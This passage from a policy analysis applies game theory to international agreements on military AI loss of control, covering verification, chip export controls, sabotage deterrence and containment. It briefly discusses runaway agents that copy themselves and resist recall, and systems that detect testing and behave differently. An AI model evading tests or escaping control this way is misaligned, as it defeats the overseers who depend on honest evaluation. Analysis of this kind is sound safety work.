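Inspections can make a government confident enough in its rival to take full care itself. Suppose the government thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival is careful, which is too low for full care to be its best choice. Inspectors pass a careful state 90% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. If the rival passes, the government's confidence rises to 91% and full care becomes its best choice, so even fairly inaccurate inspections can be enough. But inspections can also do harm. A government that started at 85% would have taken full care without any inspection. If a careful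 rival then fails by mistake, the government's confidence drops to 41%, which is too low for full care.

In this example, a state that is careful alone loses 25. A participation clause addresses the fear of that outcome by binding nobody until all the key states have joined, so a government can sign without that risk. If one key state stays out, the others have no obligations and get 0. If all join and comply, each gets 10.

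If an agreement takes effect only once every key state has ratified it, any one of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and almost thirty years later some still had not. The drafters also have to name the key states in advance, and a state that deploys its first dangerous AI agent ten years later would not be on the list.

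A participation clause does not prevent cheating. With a racing gain of 2, a state can sign, wait for the others to become careful and then receive 20 by being careless. It gains 1 for each unit of care it drops, so the expected penalty must exceed 1 per unit. A penalty slightly above 1 is enough if the others detect every shortfall, but it must be above 4 if they detect one in four. Better verification therefore allows milder penalties, which governments are more likely to impose.

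The penalty could come from trade. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, ask whether states should link the supply of global public goods to trade cooperation, which is less vulnerable to free riding. In their simple theory, the linked game is at best a coordination game, so states would still need confidence in one another even if the threat of trade sanctions succeeded. Sanctions against a great power would also hurt the countries that impose them.

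### Which agreements are stable

*Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) examines who would join an agreement when the lowest effort sets the level of the public good for everyone. In the model, each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose the level that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses the level that is best for itself. The result is the lowest of these preferred levels, with the members counting as a single player. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

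In this model, an agreement among identical states adds nothing, because they would reach the same level without it. This assumes that states find the best equilibrium by themselves, which the large groups in Texas failed to do. Caparrós and Finus therefore also consider the case where states fall short of the best level, and by more when more of them decide separately. If the members of an agreement count as one decision-maker, each new member raises the level, and the only stable outcome is that everyone joins. Caparrós and Finus admit that the assumption comes close to guaranteeing this result, but the result describes fairly well what an agreement among similar states is for.

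Unequal states need an agreement more than equal states do, but find it harder to make one. The most reluctant state holds everyone at its own preferred level of safety if it stays out, and is worse off than before if it joins and the level rises. Without payments between members, every stable agreement therefore leaves safety unchanged. With payments, at least one stable agreement raises safety and leaves every state better off than having no agreement.

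Whether an agreement can keep all the states in depends on how their interests are spread. The table applies the model to groups of three states with the same cost function as the keen, middling and reluctant states, whose preferred levels were 6, 4 and 2. Each group does best at a common level of 4. Payments can keep all three states in if their total payoff at that level is at least the sum of what each could get by being the only one to leave.

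| Preferred levels | Total with no agreement | Total if all join | Sum of what each gets by leaving | Can all three stay in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 2 | 18 | 24 | 18 | Yes |
| 6, 4, 2 | 18 | 24 | 23.5 | Only just |
| 5, 5, 2 | 18 | 24 | 24.75 | No |
| 6, 3, 3 | 22.5 | 24 | 22.5 | Yes |

In the group with levels 6, 4 and 2, the keen state gets 16 inside the agreement before any payment. If it left, the other two would settle on level 3 and the keen state would get 13.5, so it will pay at most 2.5 to stay. The reluctant state needs to receive at least 2 to stay. The middling state won't pay anything, because the other two would still choose level 4 without it. The cost-sharing scheme described earlier would therefore give both the keen state, which paid 3, and the middling state, which paid 1, a reason to leave.

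If three states have preferred safety levels of 5, 5 and 2, each of the two keen states gains too much by staying outside the agreement for all three to join. One keen state pays the reluctant state to reach 3.5, and the other benefits without paying. An agreement is easiest to sustain when only one state is very keen, because it can't leave the payment to another. It is harder to sustain when several equally worried military powers face a single careless one.

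The last row illustrates the "paradox of cooperation", a phrase Caparrós and Finus borrow from Barrett. The two reluctant states are only slightly reluctant, which makes the agreement secure but also means it adds only 1.5 to the total instead of 6. Caparrós and Finus find that this trade-off is common but not universal, and the first row is an exception.

The model assumes that members keep their agreements. It also includes no gain from racing. If outsiders got a military advantage from the members' care, they would want more in return for joining.

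### Assigning roles in advance

An agreement can sometimes work without penalties even when states are tempted to do less than their share. In *Transnational Public Goods*, Daniel Arce and Todd Sandler give an example of a weaker-link good to which two states can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units. Acting independently, one state contributes 1 and gets a payoff of 1, while the other contributes nothing and gets 3. If both contributed 2, each would get 4, but either could then get 4.5 by cutting its contribution to 1.

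Now suppose an institution picks one of three plans at random, with equal probability. In the first plan both states contribute 2. In each of the others, a different state contributes 1 while its partner contributes 2. The institution tells each state only its own contribution. A state told to contribute 1 knows that its partner will contribute 2, so it does best to obey. A state told to contribute 2 doesn't know what its partner was told, but its expected payoff is 3.25 whatever it contributes, so it has no reason to disobey. The average payoff is 3.67, which is more than even the free rider got before.

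The scheme is fragile, since a state that hears "2" is exactly indifferent between complying and contributing less, so the smallest gain from racing would make it contribute less. Defence ministries are also unlikely to set their level of testing by lottery. But Arce and Sandler compare the scheme to more familiar arrangements, such as right-of-way rules for ships and drivers, or peacekeeping duties that depend on where a crisis breaks out. States could similarly agree in advance who leads the response to a runaway agent, depending on whose networks it enters first.

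### Signatures and vetoes

Suppose that ten states field dangerous systems, nine with a 1% risk of catastrophe each and one with a 10% risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.8%. If the nine safer states sign an agreement and halve their risks while the tenth stays out, the total falls to 14.0%. If only the tenth halves its risk, the total falls to 13.2%, a larger reduction than the other nine achieve together. Under a strict weakest-link rule, where only the highest risk counts, the agreement among the nine would not reduce the total risk at all.

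States also tend to sign agreements to do what they were going to do anyway. Arce and Sandler point to the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, whose members promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels. On average, they had made two-thirds of that cut before the treaty was drafted. Britain, whose situation was very different from theirs, did not sign.

Deciding by consensus can keep the reluctant state in the agreement, but it also lets that state refuse any text that would oblige it to change. The other states must then choose between a weak agreement with that state and a strong one without it. In the three-state example, a consensus text would require level 2, the level all three would choose without an agreement. The state that blocks a text is not always the least careful one, since a careful government might object because it distrusts the inspectors, and a careless one might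 sign anything that nobody will check.

Negotiating a treaty outside a consensus forum works better for some weapons than for others. In the 1990s, supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines gave up on consensus talks and wrote their own treaty, without the United States, Russia or China. It still did a lot of good, because every mine a member does not lay is one fewer. A treaty on loss of control of AI would do much less if it left out the state fielding the most dangerous systems.

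### The A Coruña declaration

On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, but the United States and China did not (The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*). RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, counted 40 signatories by the end of February, compared with more than 60 for the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. It includes Iceland and Panama, which have no armies, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel.

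Much of the declaration bears on loss of control. The official text, REAIM (2026), begins with the benefits of military AI and then calls for a better shared understanding of its risks. The 20 principles that The Straits Times describes include risk assessments, robust testing, training for operators and clear chains of command. Others, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, have at least as much to do with the laws of war as with loss of control. The declaration is not binding. States are to share information on their national oversight "where consistent with national security", so each can withhold what a rival would most need to know.

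Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. If he is right, the declaration can't do much by itself, since it has no penalties or payments and his country's main adversaries did not sign it. If the gain from racing is smaller than he fears, governments are in an assurance game and a declaration could help, but only if those adversaries joined it.

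Support may have fallen since Seoul because fewer states will accept a more demanding text. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed poor relations between the United States and Europe, so the drop does not clearly show that stronger demands reduce support. RSIS notes that even this text omits three of the five core recommendations of the summit's own expert commission.

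### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Before their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on these weapons, but not on its legal form (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

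The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a two-year mandate. The expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". On the last scheduled day, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) described Russia as holding up the talks.

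The outcome shows how strong the veto is. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had called for negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), deputy director Verity Coyle blames the years of stalemate largely on states that used the consensus rule to obstruct progress. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Both views are reasonable, since opponents of a binding treaty stayed in the process but kept the power to block one.

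These talks are mostly about the laws of war. The main questions are whether a machine can tell civilians from combatants and judge when harm to civilians would be excessive, and who is responsible for its mistakes. The weapons under discussion select and attack targets without a person approving the strike, and some do not use AI. That definition would probably exclude a cyber agent that copies itself onto foreign hospitals' computers and a program that gives bad advice about a missile warning.

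The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban those that people cannot meaningfully control. Either rule would cover a swarm of drones that does not respond to a recall order. A predictability test written for such weapons could also serve as a model for cyber agents, even if a weapons treaty never mentions them.

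### The American and Chinese channel

The talks between the United States and China involve far fewer states but come much closer to covering loss of control. After their summit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for dangerous incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that they would probably concentrate on incidents that do major physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI. She thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

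Most of the necessary procedures do not exist yet. Paul Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. A threshold that is too low will produce too many reports to handle, since OpenAI alone warned over 100 organisations about its agents in 2026. If it is too high, the other side will usually have noticed the damage already. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that these limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

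Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that Trump and Xi had reached a broader agreement at their meeting in China, under which humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The understanding could give both governments an expectation to coordinate on, which is useful in an assurance game. But "involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or that he approves a list in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Human involvement also prevents only some losses of control, since an officer may carefully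 approve the launch of a cyber agent and still be unable to recall it.

### What outsiders could check

Both confidence and penalties depend on what one state can find out about another's safety level. Arce and Sandler classify treaty verification as a better-shot good, where the best effort counts most, and treaty enforcement as a weaker-link good. One country with excellent inspectors could therefore, in principle, inform everybody. This is optimistic for military rivals, because China would want evidence it could examine itself, and American agencies might refuse to reveal how they got theirs.

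Procedures are the easiest part of a safety level to share. A state can publish its rules on who may authorise a counterattack, when an agent has to shut down and who may waive a test. Rivals learn from such documents whether or not a government intends them to, as when the Pentagon's January memorandum revealed that a board could waive any requirement not in statute. Published rules only establish what is supposed to happen, so observers would also need to see them in use. A state could invite observers to watch its operators cut the link to an agent on a closed network and see whether the agent stops. This would fit RAND's advice to focus on procedures.

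Test results would be more informative but harder to trust. A state could run an agreed set of tests on its own machines, with observers present, and disclose only whether the system passed. It could also give the observers a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the system's files. If they later computed the same code from a deployed system, they would know it was the one that had passed, without reading its files. American and Russian inspectors used a similar compromise under the New START treaty, counting the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the design.

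The comparison with warheads makes software tests look more reliable than they are. Developers can train a system to pass a test they know in advance, and a system that detects it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. A pass also applies only to the version tested. If the Pentagon gets its suppliers' latest models within 30 days of release, as it has demanded, inspectors would have to return to test each new one.

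The hardware used to train leading AI models is hard to hide. Developers use many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings whose power lines and cooling equipment show up on satellite images. Inspectors could count the chips and meter their use, which would help them estimate how capable a state's systems might be and how many agents it could run at once. Both affect the global risk. But inspections of this kind would reveal almost nothing about how careful the state is, since careful and careless states can use identical chips. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training it, so a small military site might escape the count.

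Incidents are the one case in which inspectors can get evidence without going to look for it. An agent that breaks into foreign networks leaves traces there, as in the Hugging Face case, but the victim usually cannot tell whether the agent escaped or someone sent it. An incident channel would let the responsible state say that it had lost control, but a state that had attacked on purpose might say the same. The state would be more believable if it also supplied the means to stop the agent and a list of the machines the agent had entered, though this would expose the state's spying methods.

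METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack established how over a thousand agents had communicated, which suggests how much more outsiders can learn when a developer cooperates. The equivalent records for a military system would be classified. A government that reports its failures also looks careless next to one that hides them. If an agreement penalises incidents, states will report fewer of them, so it would be better to penalise concealment instead.

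### What secrecy rules out

Secrecy hinders verification most for the most dangerous systems. A cyber agent is valuable because it uses weaknesses that its targets don't know about. If a rival's inspectors see how it works, their government can repair those weaknesses and make the agent useless. A state might let observers watch a shut-off test on a harmless version, but the observers would have to trust the state's claim that the real agent has the same shut-off.

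Inspectors also cannot show that a state has no undeclared agents. They can examine the agents it declares, but software takes up no space and an officer can copy it in minutes. Suppose a state declares 20 well-tested agents, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and hides one untested agent with a 5% chance. Inspectors who assessed the declared agents perfectly would put the state's risk at about 2%, but the actual risk would be almost 7%.

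## Limiting who fields the systems and containing their failures

An agreement can't restrain a state that refuses to sign it or an agent that inspectors never see. But other states can act without a careless state's consent. They can try to keep it from fielding dangerous systems, or prepare to stop its failures before they become a global catastrophe.

Completely excluding a high-risk state would greatly reduce the total risk. In the earlier example, three states had risks of 1%, 1% and 10%, for a total of 11.8%. Keeping the third state from fielding any dangerous system for the whole decade would lower the total to 2.0%.

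In practice, excluding a state mostly just delays it. Suppose the third state's risk builds up evenly over the ten years and export controls make it start four years late. Its risk falls from 10% to about 6%, and the total risk falls to 8.0%. But a state that has fallen behind may skip tests to catch up, as participants in the race experiment tended to do. If that raises its risk in each remaining year by more than two-thirds, the delay makes the world less safe.

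### Chips, models and finished weapons

A state that wants to train its own advanced AI needs specialised chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should treat these chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer said. The chips could also report their location and shut down in an unauthorised country. Such controls are feasible because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones.

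The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which gives some evidence of how well such controls work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips, compared with about 20 million that the leading designers have produced. But much of the Chinese supply got around the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chinese companies also rented computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* puts Chinese models only about six months behind American ones despite the controls, though there might have been no gap without them.

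American policy has also changed direction. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence to sell certain chips to China. In November the bureau tightened the rules again and required foreign data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. Tencent's president said this could delay a future version of its main model, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

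The effect may not last, because the restrictions encourage China to make its own chips. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei, which makes China's most powerful AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Both estimates could be right, because UBS is forecasting the share of China's chips that will be made domestically, not how many chips China will have.

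None of these figures cover armed forces. A defence ministry could probably claim scarce chips ahead of commercial laboratories, and it would need few of them to run a finished cyber agent. Scarcity also doesn't make a state more careful, and it might make it less careful, because safety tests compete with training for the same chips. When computing power ran short in November, the Chinese company DeepSeek restricted its chatbot to give priority to training, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

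A state that obtains a finished model can skip the training, so governments may also want to limit transfers of models. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule creating worldwide controls on advanced model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. That May it announced that it would not enforce some of the rule's new requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Weights are much harder to control than chips, because a thief can copy them and nobody can withdraw them once they are public. Hendrycks and colleagues think securing them against the most capable states could take years of extreme effort, and recommend aiming to protect them against well-funded terrorists instead.

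Governments can also refuse to sell finished weapons to an army that cannot show how it would recall them. This works only if every supplier refuses, so export control is itself a weakest-link good. If each of four suppliers independently has a 90% chance of refusing a careless buyer, the buyer still has a 34% chance of finding a seller. The Nuclear Suppliers Group addresses this problem by coordinating exporters of nuclear materials. For chips, American senators have proposed compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

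No export control can stop a careless state that builds its own chips, models and weapons. China is moving towards that kind of self-sufficiency. Nobody could realistically exclude the United States, whose companies design the leading chips and models, even if its systems were the most dangerous. Excluding a state also means losing some influence over it. Before the November rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that leaving cloud access open let the American government see what Chinese companies were doing and gave it leverage for later.

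### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues would use chip and model controls mainly against terrorists and small pariah states, and deterrence against great powers. A state that rushes towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, endangers every other state if it loses control and could dominate them if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

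Rivals could escalate their attacks in steps. They would begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt the training data or the model so that it performed badly. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. To prevent misunderstandings, they want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

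MAIM could restrain a capable state that export controls can't stop, provided the danger comes from one very large training project. It fits less well if a state is careless with agents it already has, because those may run on ordinary computers in many places. The threat of sabotage also depends on how powerful a project is, not directly on how carefully its owner tests. A state that would face sabotage whether or not it was careful gains nothing extra from care, unless inspectors can confirm that care and rivals then hold back. Sabotage might also increase the danger, since a model with secretly corrupted weights could be harder for its owner to control.

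Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, raise other objections. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain.) They expect better algorithms and distributed training to eventually make big data centres unnecessary, so sabotage could slow progress but not stop it permanently. Developers might also use AI to find and fix their own security weaknesses, which would leave missile strikes as the only credible threat. A government could then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was secretly training a dangerous system there.

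This danger grows with the number of rivals, and the least restrained state largely determines the risk of war, because any one of them can attack. If five states each have an independent 5% chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 23%.

Secrecy makes sabotage safer for the attacker but less useful as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps an attacker hide. But a developer who blames a software bug for a failed run will simply try again. Karl Mueller notes in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a target that can't identify its attacker can't easily deter attacks by threatening to retaliate.

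Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence altogether. It could buy time for safety research, although states might train their systems to overpower rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. Deterrence could lead to nuclear escalation, but so could an unrestrained race, and they do not claim to know which is more dangerous.

### Containing another state's failure

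The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. Careful states may be unable to reduce the threat from a careless rival's agents, but they can make their own networks less vulnerable and limit the harm if an agent gets in.

Let *q* be the probability that others do not contain a state's failure. That state's contribution to global risk then falls from *p*ᵢ to *q* × *p*ᵢ. If *p*ᵢ is 10% and *q* is 0.3, the contribution falls to 3%. If the same *q* applies to all three states in the earlier example, the total risk falls from 11.8% to 3.6%, although no state has become more careful.

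To contain a runaway agent, someone has to notice it in time and stop it. Suppose three countries watch for such agents, and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing one in time. The chance that at least one does is 87.5%. If the response then works 80% of the time, containment succeeds 70% of the time, which gives the *q* of 0.3. Adding a fourth equally good observer would lower *q* to 0.25. Raising the response's success rate to 90% instead would lower it to 0.21.

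Careful states can supply much of this themselves. Working out how to stop a particular agent is close to a best-shot good, like other safety research, and the planned American–Chinese incident channel could help spread the method. Removing the agent from infected computers is closer to a summation good, since each cleaned machine helps. Hardening networks so that a break-in to one part does not open the rest also gives an agent fewer places to run. Governments have selfish reasons to harden their own hospitals and power grids, but they may again free ride on others for the shared work.

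Only nuclear-armed states can keep their nuclear command separate from other networks and require independent confirmation of any warning before acting on it. James Fearon, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, counts such separation among the options that would help preserve nuclear deterrence against much more advanced AI. The weakest-link rule applies again to this part of containment, because a mistaken launch by any nuclear state could harm everyone.

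The 2026 incidents suggest that outside observers are unreliable. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but Australia missed the agent on its Medicare portal.

### More safety at home or more containment

A careful state with a limited budget has to choose between making its own systems safer and preparing for other states' failures. The table shows how much each option lowers the total risk, in percentage points. The careful state and one other each have a risk of 1%, and the third state is either careless or equally careful.

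| What the careful state achieves | Third state's risk is 10% | Third state's risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Halves its own risk | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Eliminates its own risk | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Contains one failure in ten (*q* = 0.9) | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| Contains seven failures in ten (*q* = 0.3) | 8.2 | 2.1 |

Containment reduces the risk from every state at once, so it helps most when the total risk is large. If a state has a careless rival, containing just one failure in ten does more good than making that state's own systems perfectly safe. If all three states are careful, containing one in ten does less good than halving one state's risk. Under a strict weakest-link rule, containment would have an even greater advantage over a state's extra care with its own systems.

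The table leaves out costs, and including them could reverse the ranking. It also leaves out side benefits. For example, testing makes weapons more reliable, and better defences also protect against ordinary criminals and spies.

### How containment can make states careless

If other states will probably contain a failure, each state has less reason to prevent one. In the earlier low-risk example, a catastrophe costs each of three states 100, and care lowers a state's own risk from 10% to 1%. Suppose care costs 5. Without containment, care reduces a state's expected loss by at least 7.3, so all three are careful and the total risk is 3.0%. With *q* at 0.3, care reduces that loss by at most 2.7, so all three become careless and the total risk rises to 8.7%, nearly three times as high.

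Even though the states no longer pay for care, each one's expected loss, including the cost of care, rises from 8.0 to 8.7, before counting the cost of containment. If all three states are careless, containment would have to stop nine in ten failures to bring the risk back to 3.0%.

The result depends on the cost of care. If it is 2, the states stay careful and containment lowers the total risk to 0.9%. If it is 10, the states are careless even without containment, which lowers the total risk from 27.1% to 8.7%. Containment is therefore most clearly worthwhile against a state that would be careless anyway, and it can backfire with states that only narrowly prefer to be careful.

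In terms of the earlier stability condition, containment reduces the shared benefit of care, *b*, but not the military value of reliability, *m*. Common care is then stable if

*q* × *b* + *m* ≥ *c* + *r*.

If *b* = 3, *c* = 2 and there is no reliability benefit or racing gain, this fails once *q* drops below two-thirds. Other states could restore some of the incentive by charging a state for containing its failures, but they would have to prove whose agent had failed. The Federation of American Scientists accordingly recommends building resilience but warns that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

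### Defences that help attackers

The Federation also notes that a system that helps defenders find software weaknesses may help attackers exploit them faster. A program that enters foreign computers to remove a runaway agent needs much the same access as one designed to do damage. A rival that detects the removal program may not believe it is there to help.

Even purely defensive measures can make a rival nervous. A state with well-protected networks can release cyber agents with less fear that they will spread back home or provoke retaliation, so its racing gain may rise. Hendrycks and colleagues recall a similar problem with missile defences, which threatened to upset nuclear deterrence until the superpowers limited them by treaty in 1972. Backup power for hospitals and shared warnings carry less of this risk because they are of little use in an attack.

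### Failures that defeat containment

A single value of *q* averages over very different failures. Suppose that 8 of the careless state's 10 percentage points of risk come from agents that existing defences stop seven times in eight, and the other 2 come from agents capable enough to defeat every defence. The average *q* is still 0.3, and the state still contributes 3%, but perfecting the existing defences would remove only 1 of those 3 points.

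The remaining 2 points depend on the state that fields the agents, so everyone's safety again depends on how careful that state is. As agents become more capable, risk will also shift from the containable group to the uncontainable one unless defences improve at least as quickly. Governments might not notice the shift if they judge their defences by how well those defences have worked against ordinary agents.
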